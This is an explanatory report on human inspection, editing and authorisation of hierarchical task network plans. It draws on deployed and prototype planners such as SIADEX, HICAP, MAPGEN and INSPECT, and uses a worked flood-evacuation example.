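# Human review, editing and authority over hierarchical plans in deployed planning systems

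## What is a hierarchical plan, and what can a person do to one?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance to get a job done. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning is one of its older forms. An HTN planner breaks a large task into smaller and smaller ones until each is a step that a person or a machine can perform directly. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, date the first such program, NOAH, to 1975.

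From the 1980s on, research groups built planners of this family for armies, fire services and space missions, though many remained prototypes or ran only in trials. Their designers argued that people could read, change and approve such a plan because its parts match the way an organisation already divides its work. Nau, Au and colleagues (2011), in *SHOP2*, describe the stored recipes of an HTN planner as the "standard operating procedures" of a field, and add that most practitioners would say these recipes reflect how users think about problems. This is the opinion of people who build planners, so it is weaker evidence than a study of users would be.

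### Breaking a task down

HTN planning divides tasks into compound tasks, which must be broken down before anyone can carry them out, and primitive actions, which need no further breaking down. Planning papers often call a primitive action an "operator", but from here on this report uses that word only for the person who uses the planner and reviews, changes or approves its plan.

A method is a stored way of breaking a compound task into subtasks, together with the conditions under which it applies. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) gives the example of a rescue boat looking for tsunami survivors. The task "explore the coast of the island" has two methods. The boat surveys the whole perimeter if it has not yet explored any of the coast, and only the unexplored part if it has already covered some. Replacing a task with the subtasks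 of a chosen method is called a decomposition, and the decompositions together form the plan's task tree.

In this invented example, a river is rising and 300 people must leave a town. The compound task "evacuate the town" has one method, with the subtasks Assemble, Transport and Receive. Transport can be done in two ways.

| | Transport by bus | Transport by boat |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3 buses of 50 seats | 5 boats of 20 seats |
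| People per trip | 150 | 100 |
| Trips needed | 2 | 3 |
| Round trip | 90 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Last arrival | 135 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Conditions | bridge open, police escort | jetty, life jackets |

The clock starts at the first departure. The buses arrive at minute 45, are back in town at minute 90, and arrive again at minute 135; the boats arrive at minutes 30, 90 and 150. Two more facts matter. Assemble needs the same police unit that would escort the buses, and Receive takes place at a school by the road. If the planner picks the buses, the tree might look like this:

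- Evacuate the town
  - Assemble
    - police unit knocks on doors
    - police unit gathers people in the square
  - Transport (method: by bus)
    - buses take 150 people to the school, under escort
    - buses return empty, with the escort
    - buses take 150 people to the school, under escort
  - Receive
    - staff open the school
    - staff register arrivals

*Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes a hierarchical plan as a tree whose leaves are primitive actions and whose internal nodes are compound tasks. The actions need not happen in the order the leaves are written. For example, a method might require only that staff open the school before the first bus arrives. Planners that allow this produce partially ordered plans, in which subtasks from different branches may overlap.

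### How the planner picks a method

SHOP2, the Maryland planner that Nau and colleagues describe, won an award for distinguished performance at the 2002 International Planning Competition. It plans forward in time and keeps a description of the world at the point it has reached. At each step it takes a task that no other remaining task must precede. If the task is a primitive action whose conditions hold, SHOP2 adds it to the plan and updates the description. If the task is compound, SHOP2 picks a method whose conditions currently hold and replaces the task with that method's subtasks. If the action's conditions don't hold or no method applies, SHOP2 returns to an earlier choice and tries another. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) describes the same backtracking in SHOP3, the successor program.

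When the bridge is open, an escort is free, and a jetty and life jackets are available, the conditions allow both buses and boats, so something else must determine the choice. A domain author (the person who writes the methods) may put both options into a single method as an if-then-else. If the bus clause comes first, SHOP2 uses the buses whenever their conditions hold and does not evaluate the boat option. The author may also have SHOP2 sort the ways of satisfying a condition by cost, lowest first, or search within a time limit for the plan with the lowest total cost. If cost means the time of the last arrival, the buses have the lower cost by 15 minutes. None of these approaches accounts for how frail the passengers are or how the river looks from the jetty unless somebody has written that into the methods.

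Even a condition like "bridge open" can be read in two ways. Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, shows that HTN planners differ in when they require a method's condition to hold. In the SHOP family, it must hold immediately before the first action the method produces. In the planning competition's input language, it need only hold at some point before that action. In Oates's example, a robot ships an order while a separate task closes the loading bay and later reopens it. The five actions can run in 30 different orders. The stricter reading accepts 19 of them, while the weaker one accepts all 30, including some in which the robot starts shipping while the bay is closed.

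Under the weaker reading, the evacuation plan could check the bridge, let engineers close it for an inspection, and then send the buses. The stricter reading rules that out but covers only the first departure. If the bridge closes at minute 60, 150 people are stuck in town unless the author has also attached the condition to each crossing. In every case the planner checks its own description of the bridge, which is only as accurate as the last report it received.

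### The list, the tree and the model

A person who wants to check the evacuation plan has three different objects to look at.

The first is the finished list of actions, which people will carry out. Here it has seven lines, and a reader can use it to check many things, including that two convoys of 150 make 300, that nobody boards before the police have gathered them, and that the last bus arrives at minute 135. But the list does not show that buses were chosen over boats, or why there is an escort.

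The task tree also shows the choices. It groups the three bus movements under one method for one task, so a reader can see that they are kept or dropped together. It also makes it easier to notice that the same police unit appears under both Assemble and Transport. Georgievski and Aiello class a clash over a shared resource as a harmful interaction between parts of a plan, which planners remove by adding constraints, for instance on the order of two tasks. Such a constraint can delay the plan. Suppose the police need an hour to gather all 300 people, working at an even pace. The buses then leave at minute 60 and the last passengers arrive at minute 195. Sending the first convoy as soon as 150 people are ready doesn't help, because the police have to escort it and return before they can gather the rest. The boats need no escort, so they can leave with the first 100 people at minute 20 and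 finish at minute 170. The buses are faster when Transport is considered alone, but here they finish 25 minutes after the boats, and a reader who looks only at the Transport branch will miss this.

The tree records only the method that the planner used for each task. The alternatives are in the domain model, the library of tasks, methods and actions that people write before planning starts. *HDDL* (2019) sets out a common notation for such models, the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language, in which each method maps a compound task to a predefined network of smaller tasks. A person has to read the model to discover that it assumes 50 seats on every bus, or that nobody wrote a method for moving people on foot.

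Errors in the model do the most damage because they recur in every plan that uses the faulty part, and a correct planner does not prevent them. Nau and colleagues can prove that SHOP2's procedure yields correct plans if the domain description is correct. Its predecessor, SHOP, entered the 2000 competition with descriptions that the team had written by hand. Mistakes in two of them led SHOP to return wrong solutions, and the judges disqualified it in those domains. The team were specialists working on small, fully specified puzzles. A similar mistake in a model of how a county evacuates a town would be harder to detect, because there are no official solutions to check the plans against.

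HTN planning depends more on its domain model than other kinds of planning do. Georgievski and Aiello attribute the method's speed to this rich domain knowledge, along with the long-running complaint that it encodes too much of the solution in advance. The person who reviews a plan often did not help build the model. O-Plan2, a planner developed at the University of Edinburgh partly with US Air Force support, makes this division explicit. Tate (1994), in *Mixed Initiative Planning in O-Plan2*, describes separate roles for the domain expert, who sets the bounds of the application; the specialists who fill in detail; and the planner's user.

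### Inspecting, editing and authorising

Inspecting a plan means reading it, at any of these layers, without changing it. For example, an operator might check where the police unit is at minute 45 and find it arriving at the school while 150 people still wait in town. What the operator can find depends partly on the display. Tate, Drabble and Dalton (1995), in *An Engineer's Approach to the Application of Knowledge Based Planning and Scheduling*, distinguish plan views, such as charts and structure diagrams, from world views, such as simulations and animations. A chart would expose the double booking of the police, but an operator would sooner notice on a map that the school is far from the water.

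An operator can act on the same concern by editing the list, the tree or the model. Suppose she distrusts the bridge. She can delete the three bus movements from the list and type in five boat movements, or she can change the tree by telling the planner to use the boat method for Transport and letting it produce those five movements itself. Either way, Receive still takes place at a school by the road, and 300 people will land somewhere else unless she or the planner catches the mismatch. She could also change the model, say by writing a bus method that needs no police escort, which would alter every later evacuation plan as well as this one. The first two edits are overrides because an operator's decision replaces one that the planner made.

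Authorising a plan changes what people may do with it but not its content. Tate separates two permissions. Authority to plan lets someone work out a named option, for a named phase, to a stated level of detail. Authority to execute lets someone carry out a named phase. With separate permissions, a county's emergency coordinator could tell her staff to plan the boat option down to individual boatloads and to start the Assemble phase at once, but nobody could launch a boat yet. She could not do this with a single approval of the whole plan. Assemble is the same under both options, so she loses nothing by starting it before she chooses between them.

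### From automatic planner to plan editor

Planning systems differ in how much of this work they leave to a person. In the most automatic systems, the operator supplies a goal and receives a finished plan. Myers (1996), in *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, described existing planners as stand-alone black boxes that severely restricted users' influence on the result. She proposed a planner that takes high-level advice ("keep people off the water after dark", in the evacuation) and does the planning itself. *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, a paper on a later Edinburgh planner, raises a different objection to black-box planners, that full automation is unacceptable in many situations where human responsibility is paramount.

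Mixed-initiative planning lies in the middle, with person and program both proposing, changing and completing parts of one plan. O-Plan2's architecture puts neither in charge. Tate describes two extremes that it permits. In one, the user makes the main decompositions and the system fills in the details. In the other, the system plans alone and occasionally asks the user to make a predefined kind of decision. He expected practical use to fall between these, with both sides adding constraints to the same unfinished plan.

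In other systems, the person builds the plan and the program helps. *PASSAT* (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002) describes a system from the research institute SRI International with a library of templates (its name for methods) that hold standard operating procedures and earlier cases. For each open task, the user can apply a template, write the subtasks by hand, sketch a solution or drop the task (Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, *Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*). The user can also request automated expansion. *Using Guidelines to Constrain Interactive Case-Based HTN Planning* (Muñoz-Avila, McFarlane and colleagues) presents HICAP, which joins an editor for task hierarchies to a planner that works from stored cases. *HierarchiCraft* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for overseeing agents based on language models. Its users can pick another decomposition, edit a node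 of the tree directly, or write a new method in ordinary English, which changes the planning model as well as the plan.

A plain plan editor makes no decisions. APGEN, a tool that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has used on a number of spacecraft missions, stores activities at fixed times, calculates the resources they consume and flags problems, but cannot work out how to fix them. With such a tool, the evacuation staff would learn that the police unit was assigned to two places at once and would have to resolve the conflict themselves.

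A single system can cover most of this range. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN* (Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues) describes a system that put an automated planner behind APGEN's screens for the team that ran two Mars rovers from January 2004. Unlike a textbook HTN planner, MAPGEN reasons mainly about time and resource constraints, but it also expands activities into sub-activities. Operators could ask it to plan everything, to insert a chosen set of observations, or to place one activity near a chosen time. Planning everything at once did well on the number of observations included, but operators rarely used this option because they had to explain the plan at an approval meeting, and a plan produced all at once had no structure they could explain.

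## Which of these planners reached working operators, and what did the operators see?

Among these planners, MAPGEN has the clearest record of routine use. The Mars rover teams used it daily and saw activities laid out along a timeline. For most of the others, the record ends with a research group demonstrating a prototype, or sometimes with officers or fire staff trying it in an exercise.

The table gives the furthest stage for which there is evidence. SOCAP applied SIPE-2, a hierarchical planner from SRI International, to military crisis planning. CADET took an outline of a brigade's battle and filled in the detail. The US Army's Command Post of the Future, in the last row, is not an HTN planner. It is included because it reached thousands of working staff, and because its developers also had to decide how much of the stored procedures those staff could see and change.

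| System | Intended users | Furthest stage documented | What the system displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Plan2 | Planning staff, including military | Prototype | Charts and structure diagrams of the plan; simulations |
| SOCAP / SIPE-2 | Joint military staffs | Demonstrated prototype | Network of linked actions |
| HICAP | Military planners of civilian evacuations | Prototype | Editable task hierarchy |
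| PASSAT | Military planning staff | Prototype | Open tasks and the templates that could expand them |
| CADET | Army brigade staff | Trial with officers | Matrix of activities against time |
| SIADEX | Forest-fire directors and their staff | Planner added to the staff's map software by 2007; use at a fire not documented | Map for entering the problem; timetable or Gantt chart for the plan |
| MAPGEN | Mars rover operations team | Routine use | Timeline of activities |
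| Command Post of the Future | Army command staffs | Routine use | Shared maps, tables and timelines |

O-Plan2, HICAP and PASSAT showed users the structure of the plan, but all three are prototypes. The two systems in routine use showed timelines, maps and tables. Research groups built the prototypes to try out ideas about planning, so their lack of working users is little evidence that operators rejected task trees.

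Some prototypes may also have gone further than the table shows. In *Planning with Templates* (2005), Dyer, Cross and colleagues introduced papers from Active Templates, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 1998, mainly for special operations. They wrote that nearly every prototype had found someone to develop it further and that some were in operational use. They did not say which ones, and Dyer had managed the programme, so this is partly a sponsor's assessment of its own work. They also mentioned that SHOP was used to extend an evacuation planner, but not whether anyone who runs evacuations used the result.

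### SIADEX and the Andalusian fire service

Andalusia, in southern Spain, has 4.3 million hectares of forest land and a regional fire-fighting plan called INFOCA. From 2003 the region's environment ministry paid a group at the University of Granada to build SIADEX, an HTN planner to help design responses to forest fires. Its intended users were fire directors, who make the main decisions during a fire, and their technical and administrative staff, who send out orders, follow progress and keep records.

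The planner needed detailed information about the fire service, including its 32 facilities, 341 brigades, 94 pumping vehicles and 27 spraying helicopters, according to *Reducing the impact of AI Planning on end users*, a 2007 workshop paper by Castillo, Fdez-Olivares and colleagues. Staff already looked up and updated this information every day. To avoid making them enter it twice, the developers put it in one shared store that people could reach through a web browser and the planner could read directly.

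The developers described the process in a demonstration paper for ICAPS (2006), the main conference on automated planning. Technical staff first described the fire. They marked the target areas, chose the general attack procedures and estimated how many resources to use, either in a web browser or, more easily, through an add-on to ArcView, a mapping program. A translator then converted the stored description into the planner's input language. The planner worked forward in time, as SHOP2 does, and returned a plan if it found one. Staff could open the plan in Microsoft Excel as a timetable or in Microsoft Project as a Gantt chart, which shows each action as a bar along a time axis. Once they launched the plan, everyone with a responsibility at the fire would receive it and could follow its progress in a browser.

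Actions in these plans could have a time range instead of a fixed time. *Researchers of the UGR develop an intelligent system*, a University of Granada press release from the project's early years, gives the example of an aircraft that has to refuel at some point between 10:00 and 10:30. The planner also recorded which actions depended on which, so a delay could shift later actions without a new plan.

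A reviewer might look at the list, the tree or the model, and the fire staff clearly had the list. They could also browse a hierarchy, but one of objects such as places, vehicles and brigades. The developers state that knowledge about the domain, its tasks and its actions was "only visible for the development team". The staff therefore chose the tasks at the top of the tree and read the actions at the bottom, without access to the methods that connected them. If a row in the spreadsheet sent a brigade to the northern flank at 11:20, a director could check that the brigade existed and could get there in time, but she could not look in the model to see whether the planner had tried a helicopter first or which condition had ruled it out.

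Castillo and colleagues report that the fire service had never written its protocols in a formal process language. The team coded the methods by hand from the service's training and working documents, using an extended planning language that the fire staff could not read. Only a planning expert could update the methods. "We were not happy with this decision", the team wrote, because it made the staff dependent on the developers for any change to the staff's own procedures.

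The planner produced a file with every time constraint, the object assigned to each role, and notes gathered during the search. The team converted this file into a timetable, a spreadsheet, a Gantt chart or a format that the technical staff already used. Castillo and colleagues call this conversion the easiest part of the integration. The charts left out some of the file's contents. A view that explained the planner's choices would also have needed at least some of the hand-coded methods, in a form that fire staff could follow.

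### What followed the plan to deploy it

In 2006 the developers estimated that SIADEX was 75% complete, with plan repair the most important unfinished part. They intended to install the shared store of information for that summer's fire season and test the planner on real fires, then deploy the planner fully in the summer of 2007. In its release, the university had set a more modest goal of having SIADEX ready around mid-2006, mainly as a virtual training system for fire staff.

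In November 2006, Science|Business' *Granada* (2006) advertised the system as a licensing opportunity and reported that the researchers were still working on how to update plans as a fire changed. By the time of the 2007 workshop paper, the planner was available from a toolbar button in the staff's mapping software. Castillo and colleagues wrote that it had entered the staff's working environment "silently" and that they were still working on the project. They don't report any fire at which a director used one of its plans, or how often anyone used the planner.

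However, a December 2008 entry on SIADEX in the *Inventario de tecnologías disponibles en España para la lucha contra la desertificación*, from Spain's environment ministry (MITECO), states that the planner "will improve" the design of fire-fighting plans, which technicians "currently" make by hand. Taken literally, this means that SIADEX had not entered ordinary use more than a year after the date for full deployment. Inventory entries can easily reuse older project descriptions, though, so the future tense is weaker evidence than the date suggests. The entry also records that the university had transferred the technology for commercial use to IActive Intelligent Solutions, a company founded by members of the research group.

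Francisco Palao, one of the developers, dates the project to 2003 to 2006 in his doctoral thesis, *Notación gráfica para la representación de dominios de planificación jerárquica* (Palao Reinés, 2011). He then describes the planner's later use in IActive's products, which included a tourism guide for the city of Granada and an evacuation planner for Spain's military emergencies unit. He counts four or five users a year from 2006 to 2009 and 38 in 2010. These users were engineers who built applications with the planner, so the figures don't show whether any fire director used it.

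The ministry's inventory placed SIADEX within SIGDIF, the region's integrated system for managing forest fires. In March 2024 ESMARTCITY (2024) reported that Andalusia had presented a new SIGDIF, which cost about 2.5 million euros and was based on Tecnosylva's fiResponse. It includes a fire simulator and a module for designing and tracking operations plans. The report doesn't mention SIADEX or automatic plan generation. Andalusia's fire service has therefore moved to another supplier's software, but we can't tell from this change when SIADEX ceased to be part of SIGDIF or whether it was ever in regular use. The evidence supports calling SIADEX only an advanced prototype that reached the staff's desktops.

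### The Command Post of the Future

Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues (2012) report in *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* that the US Army had installed thousands of Command Post of the Future systems since 2004, and that staffs used them every day at hundreds of command posts, from corps down to battalion. The software is a shared workspace in which several people can build maps, tables and timelines at once and see each other's changes as they happen. Staffs used it to plan missions, brief commanders and make storyboards, which are one-page summaries of events such as the loss of an aircraft.

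The software came with few built-in procedures, so staff could work in their own way but had to do a lot of clicking. Outlining a storyboard alone could take many minutes. The AI component that the Army added from 2010 addressed this by recording the steps as a user carried out a task once. It then replaced the particular values in the recording with variables, turned repeated sequences into loops where it could, and stored the result as a procedure that staff could run on the next event. Rules could start such a procedure at a set time, when a piece of data changed, or when something changed in a marked area of the map.

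The program produced storyboards, notices and simple reports, while the soldiers still made the operational plans. Its learned procedures resemble HTN methods in that both are recipes with blanks to fill in, but it had no model of military operations and did not search among alternative methods for a way to accomplish a mission. The success of this component is therefore no evidence that soldiers will accept a generated plan.

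The developers' experience offers some evidence about what staff can read. They first considered recording each basic change to the data, such as moving an item to the front of its container. This was simple to program but gave long procedures that people found hard to follow. They then added a layer of software that translated these changes into the kind of steps people use to describe their own work, such as centring a map on a unit. The new steps were easier to understand and edit, and the program also generalised from them more successfully.

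The Army assessed the component in May 2010 during a unit's three-week training rotation and approved it based on questionnaires. In the first release, ordinary users could run procedures from a shared library, but only a small group of "library builders", mostly trainers and field support staff, could change them or teach the program new ones. Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues give two reasons for the restriction. A user might teach a procedure that damaged important data or interfered with the system, and units rotated so often that many soldiers learned the software informally from colleagues and never understood it well enough to foresee those effects. The developers found the decision difficult, and by 2012 they had delivered an editor for the next release.

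Both development teams at first kept ordinary staff away from the stored procedures, and later regretted it. But the Army's library builders, who were typically not software engineers, worked alongside the units and could deliver a requested change in days or weeks, when the software's normal release cycle was 18 months. The Andalusian staff had to go through a planning specialist. The Army units also took up simple procedures more readily than complicated ones. The storyboard procedure spread by word of mouth because its output looked like what soldiers already made by hand. Far fewer people took up a larger procedure for managing reports of significant events, which required everyone to switch at the same time. These are the developers' impressions from visiting the units, without counts of use.

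### Why some designers wanted the hierarchy on the screen

Designers who wanted people to see a plan's structure had doubts about full automation. Dyer and colleagues argue that machines usually know less than people and understand the situation less well, so a planner that works alone suits a narrower range of problems. To supply the missing judgement, a person has to see where a choice is open. Complex problems must therefore be broken down until each choice is simple enough for a person to make, and the screen should ideally show what each choice implies for the rest. The Edinburgh group's objection to full automation, described earlier, was about responsibility rather than knowledge.

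Dyer and colleagues add that people find successful mixed-initiative systems easier to understand and adopt them more readily. This is a general observation in their introduction to a journal issue, and they do not compare users who could see a hierarchy with users who could not. That comparison matters because a system can be mixed-initiative without showing a task tree, as with MAPGEN, which showed a timeline.

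Another reason was vocabulary. Dyer and colleagues want templates shown explicitly on the screen so that staff can work with steps they already know from training. Comirem, a resource scheduler described in the same journal issue, was developed from close observation of human planners, who wanted to vary the level of detail and degree of automation with the circumstances. A tree with familiar names at each level would suit such users, though the benefit depends on who wrote the names. If the SIADEX team had put its model on the fire directors' screens, the directors would have seen their own protocols written in a planning language.

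The designers also knew that their models were incomplete. Dyer and colleagues point out that users generally know much more about their field than a software developer does, and that a template can lay out what a problem requires even when no method for solving it is known. A template also lets staff separate the familiar parts of a new problem, which the machine can handle, from the parts that need thought. PASSAT's hand-written subtasks fit this approach. In the flood evacuation from the previous section, nobody had written a method for moving people on foot, so if the bridge closed and the jetty flooded, a planner that returned only finished lists would return nothing. A visible tree could show that Assemble and Receive were worked out and Transport was still open, so the emergency coordinator would know which part she had to plan herself.

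Castillo and colleagues on the SIADEX team wanted planning technology to be "as transparent as possible", meaning that staff should hardly notice it. The planner should be a button in a program they already used, and nobody should have to learn a planning language to use it. Staff could still be shown the planner's model under this approach, as long as the model was readable. Castillo and colleagues expected that, as the regional government introduced standard process languages, fire staff would learn to write their protocols in one of them and the planner could take its methods from there. IActive later developed a notation that drew tasks, methods and actions as linked shapes in a diagram. Palao Reinés designed it mainly for software engineers, but he reports that experts in a field could use it to follow the basic structure of a model while they checked the plans it produced.

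## How could a plan be checked against doctrine and standard procedures?

Experts who can follow a planner's model can compare it with doctrine, their organisation's official written guidance on how to do particular kinds of task. If a domain author writes each method from a passage of doctrine, a reviewer who knows the manual can trace every decomposition in a finished plan to its passage and check the plan one branch at a time. In the flood evacuation, the top method might come from a paragraph of the county's emergency manual instructing staff to assemble people, transport them and register them on arrival. If a plan had no Receive branch, the reviewer could look up the paragraph it violated.

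The SIADEX team wrote its methods from the fire service's documents, but the fire staff could not see the methods. HICAP, a prototype from the Naval Research Laboratory and the University of Maryland, displayed the doctrine on screen.

### Doctrine as the top of the tree

HICAP was a system for planning military evacuations of civilians from foreign countries. *HICAP* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and colleagues, 1999) explains the need for it with Operation Eastern Exit, the evacuation from Mogadishu in January 1991. Doctrine requires troops to inspect evacuees before they board military transport. Nobody assigned that task to a ground team, and one evacuee produced a weapon during a helicopter flight. It was confiscated at once, but the developers saw the episode as a sign of how easily people lose track of a task when a plan has hundreds of them.

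The team turned a 1994 draft of the US military's joint publication on these evacuations into a hierarchy of more than 200 tasks. The top level includes preparing a staging base, sending in a forward command element, sending in the main force, carrying out the evacuation and preparing a safe haven. Each of these guideline tasks has a single method with no conditions, so HICAP expands them all at the start. The user sees the doctrine as an expanded tree, next to a chart of the units responsible for each task, and can delete a branch, replace it or add tasks.

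Doctrine only partly covers the most concrete level of planning, where staff assign particular resources to particular tasks. At this level, HICAP relied on stored cases, some from operating manuals and some from reports of past evacuations. When the user selected one of the lowest tasks in the tree, the program listed cases with possible ways to break it down, along with questions about the situation.

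Muñoz-Avila and colleagues use the example of choosing where evacuees should assemble. Standard procedure is to gather them in the embassy. HICAP prompts the user to say whether there are hostile forces between the embassy and the evacuees. If the user answers "uncertain", the top-ranked case becomes one for handling unknown hostile presence, which produces two subtasks. The first, sending an unmanned aircraft to look, is a primitive action. The second, determining whether hostile forces are present, brings up more questions. If the aircraft finds hostile forces, a further answer can lead to the solution from Eastern Exit, in which an escorted convoy collected evacuees from several places and took them to the embassy.

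In HICAP, a user could apply a case based on a standard procedure only after answering all its questions, with every answer matching. A user could apply a case from a past operation even when some answers were missing or different. HICAP ranked cases by subtracting the number of mismatched answers from the number of matches and dividing by the number of questions in the case. With four questions, three matches and one mismatch score 0.5, while three matches and one unanswered question score 0.75.

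A reviewer of a HICAP plan could therefore trace the upper branches to doctrine and many of the lower ones to a manual or a named operation. The developers claim that all plans made with the tool accord with the doctrine "or user modifications of them". The exception for user modifications weakens this claim, because a plan would still satisfy it after a user deleted the inspection of evacuees. Neither paper describes a warning for such a deletion. HICAP would have shown the Eastern Exit planners the inspection task, which might have been enough, but it did not enforce the task.

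### What the simulator experiment measured

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested HICAP on one decision, how to move 64 evacuees from a crossroads outside a city to an embassy inside it. There were four options: eight armoured trucks or eight transport helicopters, each with or without an escort of eight tanks or attack helicopters. The hostile forces were two-person teams with automatic rifles and a missile launcher. The teams had anti-tank missiles in one scenario and anti-air missiles in the other, and they held the same positions in both.

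One researcher ran a Marine Corps version of ModSAF, a combat simulator the US Army developed for training exercises. Another used HICAP without knowing what weapons the hostile teams had, and had to find out through the program's questions. The team simulated every option ten times in each scenario, for a total of 80 runs, because small random differences could change the outcome of a battle. The table gives the average casualties per run, counting evacuees individually and military forces by unit.

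| Option | Anti-tank: evacuees | Anti-tank: friendly units | Anti-tank: hostile units | Anti-air: evacuees | Anti-air: friendly units | Anti-air: hostile units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 6.4 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Trucks with tanks | 3.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Helicopters | 56.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 64.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Helicopters with attack helicopters | 0 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

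With HICAP, the researcher chose escorted helicopters against anti-tank missiles and escorted trucks against anti-air missiles, and there were no evacuee casualties in either scenario. The team compared this with three fixed strategies. Averaging the relevant rows gives 16.4 evacuee casualties in the anti-tank scenario and 21.0 in the anti-air scenario for choosing at random, 1.6 and 10.0 for always sending an escort, and 3.2 and 0 for always using escorted trucks, the most common choice in real evacuations of the preceding decade.

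HICAP's advantage over the most common choice comes entirely from the anti-tank scenario, because both led to the same option in the other scenario. Even in the anti-tank scenario, the difference in evacuee casualties is uncertain, since the average of 3.2 is about one standard error from zero (standard deviation 10.1 over ten runs). The difference in friendly losses, 7.4 units against 0.8, is much too large to be due to chance.

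None of the three strategies used information about the enemy, so the experiment mainly measured the value of finding out which missiles the enemy has before choosing a vehicle. It did not include a planner who had the same information but no HICAP. The 80 runs capture the simulator's randomness, but only one person used the program, so the results don't show how other users would have done. The doctrine tree played no part, because the task was a single tactical choice. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues present the result as showing the importance of past cases over standard procedures. They were still preparing an experiment on a complete evacuation plan, and the *HICAP* paper promised controlled studies with military planners later.

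### Plan critics

A program can also check plans that people write themselves. INSPECT, a tool from the University of Southern California, did this for air campaign plans that staff typed into an editor. Valente, Gil and Swartout (1997), in *INSPECT*, worked with Air Force experts at the Pentagon who used a method called strategies-to-tasks, in which planners break a national goal down through military objectives to operational tasks. In one example, the national goal of survival leads to air superiority, then to suppressing the enemy's air sorties, and finally to destroying hardened support buildings at airbases. The aim was to stop planners from choosing targets without asking what they were for, since they might, for instance, destroy a bridge early in a campaign that their own forces would need later.

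These plans had hundreds or thousands of entries, and INSPECT searched them for several kinds of fault:

- an objective with nothing above it, or nothing below it when it needed more detail
- no objective for one of the basic tenets of air power in Air Force doctrine, such as force protection
- an objective with too many parents, which suggests that a parent is too general or that the planner used links to show priority
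- objectives whose required order in time was contradictory
- an objective for which no suitable aircraft was available
- an objective that was narrower than the one supposed to break it down

INSPECT listed the faults as warnings, cautions and notes, headings that pilots already knew, and gave an explanation and possible fixes for each fault. Unlike HICAP, it needed no library of methods, because it examined the links in a tree that people had drawn. In the flood evacuation, this kind of check would catch a Transport task with no actions under it, or a police patrol that served no objective.

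The experts had suggested these checks because they expected novices to make such mistakes, but INSPECT found faults in every plan the experts themselves had written. This is good evidence that people overlook structural faults in large plans, even when they know the method well. Valente and colleagues do not report how many plans there were, how many faults each contained or how many would have mattered in a real campaign. The tool appeared in demonstrations in June 1996 and January 1997 and in an Air Force exercise in 1998, according to *Research in Planning*, a page from the IKCAP research group. Another IKCAP page, *An Air Campaign Planning Evaluation Aid*, describes funding to move the tool into a planner intended for the Air Force's battle management software, but that is still short of routine use.

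The developers first offered the experts six kinds of check, including compliance with doctrine. The experts thought that enforcing doctrine could become a "quagmire" and chose consistency checking. The developers had expected target ranking to be the most popular option, but the experts doubted that anyone could put the necessary knowledge into words. The check on the tenets of air power came from doctrine, but it only tested whether the plan had an objective of each kind, which is far easier to check than whether the plan pursues the objective in the approved way.

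The experts also expected the criteria to change with the situation and with institutional practice. *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems* (Valente, Blythe and colleagues, 1999) describes a follow-up tool that let users add their own checks by answering questions. After a day's training, four Army officers each tried to add four checks to a critic for battle plans, two with the tool and two without. One check compared the force available for each task with the force that standard practice requires. The officers added more checks with the tool, worked faster and made fewer mistakes. A fifth officer, who had no programming experience, added two checks after a 45-minute demonstration. These results, which the developers called preliminary, suggest that the people who know the standards could maintain the checks themselves, which the Andalusian fire staff could not do with SIADEX's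 methods.

### Could this list have come from the model?

Formal plan verification is a stricter check. It takes a domain model, a starting situation and a list of actions, and determines whether someone could carry out the actions in that order and whether the planner's methods could have produced exactly that list from the original task.

The second condition can rule out good plans. Suppose everyone in the flooded town is already in the square. One bus convoy takes 150 people and arrives at minute 45. The boats take 100 people, arrive at minute 30, return, and bring the last 50 at minute 90. If somebody meets the boats, everyone is out 45 minutes earlier than with buses alone. But the model has separate methods for buses and boats and none that combines them, so a verifier would reject this plan.

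Verification is also computationally hard. Without a hierarchy, a program can go through the list of actions once, checking that each is possible and that the goal holds at the end. With a hierarchy, it must also find a task tree that fits the plan. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer to such a problem quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

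The proof uses a known hard puzzle, which is to pick a limited number of junctions on a road map so that every road has a picked junction on at least one end. The paper's example has five junctions, six roads and a limit of three picks. The planning version has one action for each junction, and the list to verify contains each action six times, 30 in all. Each road becomes a task that produces the action for one of its two ends. Two more tasks each produce six copies of one action, which uses up the copies for the two unpicked junctions. Twelve filler tasks produce the remaining 12 actions, one each. The list fits the model only if three junctions are enough to touch all six roads, so a fast verifier would also solve the puzzle quickly.

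The actions in this construction have no conditions or effects, and the tree is only two levels deep, so the only difficulty is working out which task each action came from. A human reviewer with a flat list of actions can have the same trouble, for example when a bus movement might belong to either the evacuation or a hospital transfer. Verification becomes tractable when every method puts its subtasks in a fixed order, because it is then equivalent to checking whether a sentence fits a grammar.

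Checking a plan can still be hard even when the verifier has the methods the planner used, because it may have to match identical actions to different tasks, as Behnke and colleagues show. The International Planning Competition has planners return the task tree along with the actions, in a set format that organisers can check quickly. But if a person edits the action list by hand, or another program shortens it afterwards, the tree no longer matches the actions and the verifier has to search for a new one. Behnke and colleagues give such changes as a main reason for verifying plans.

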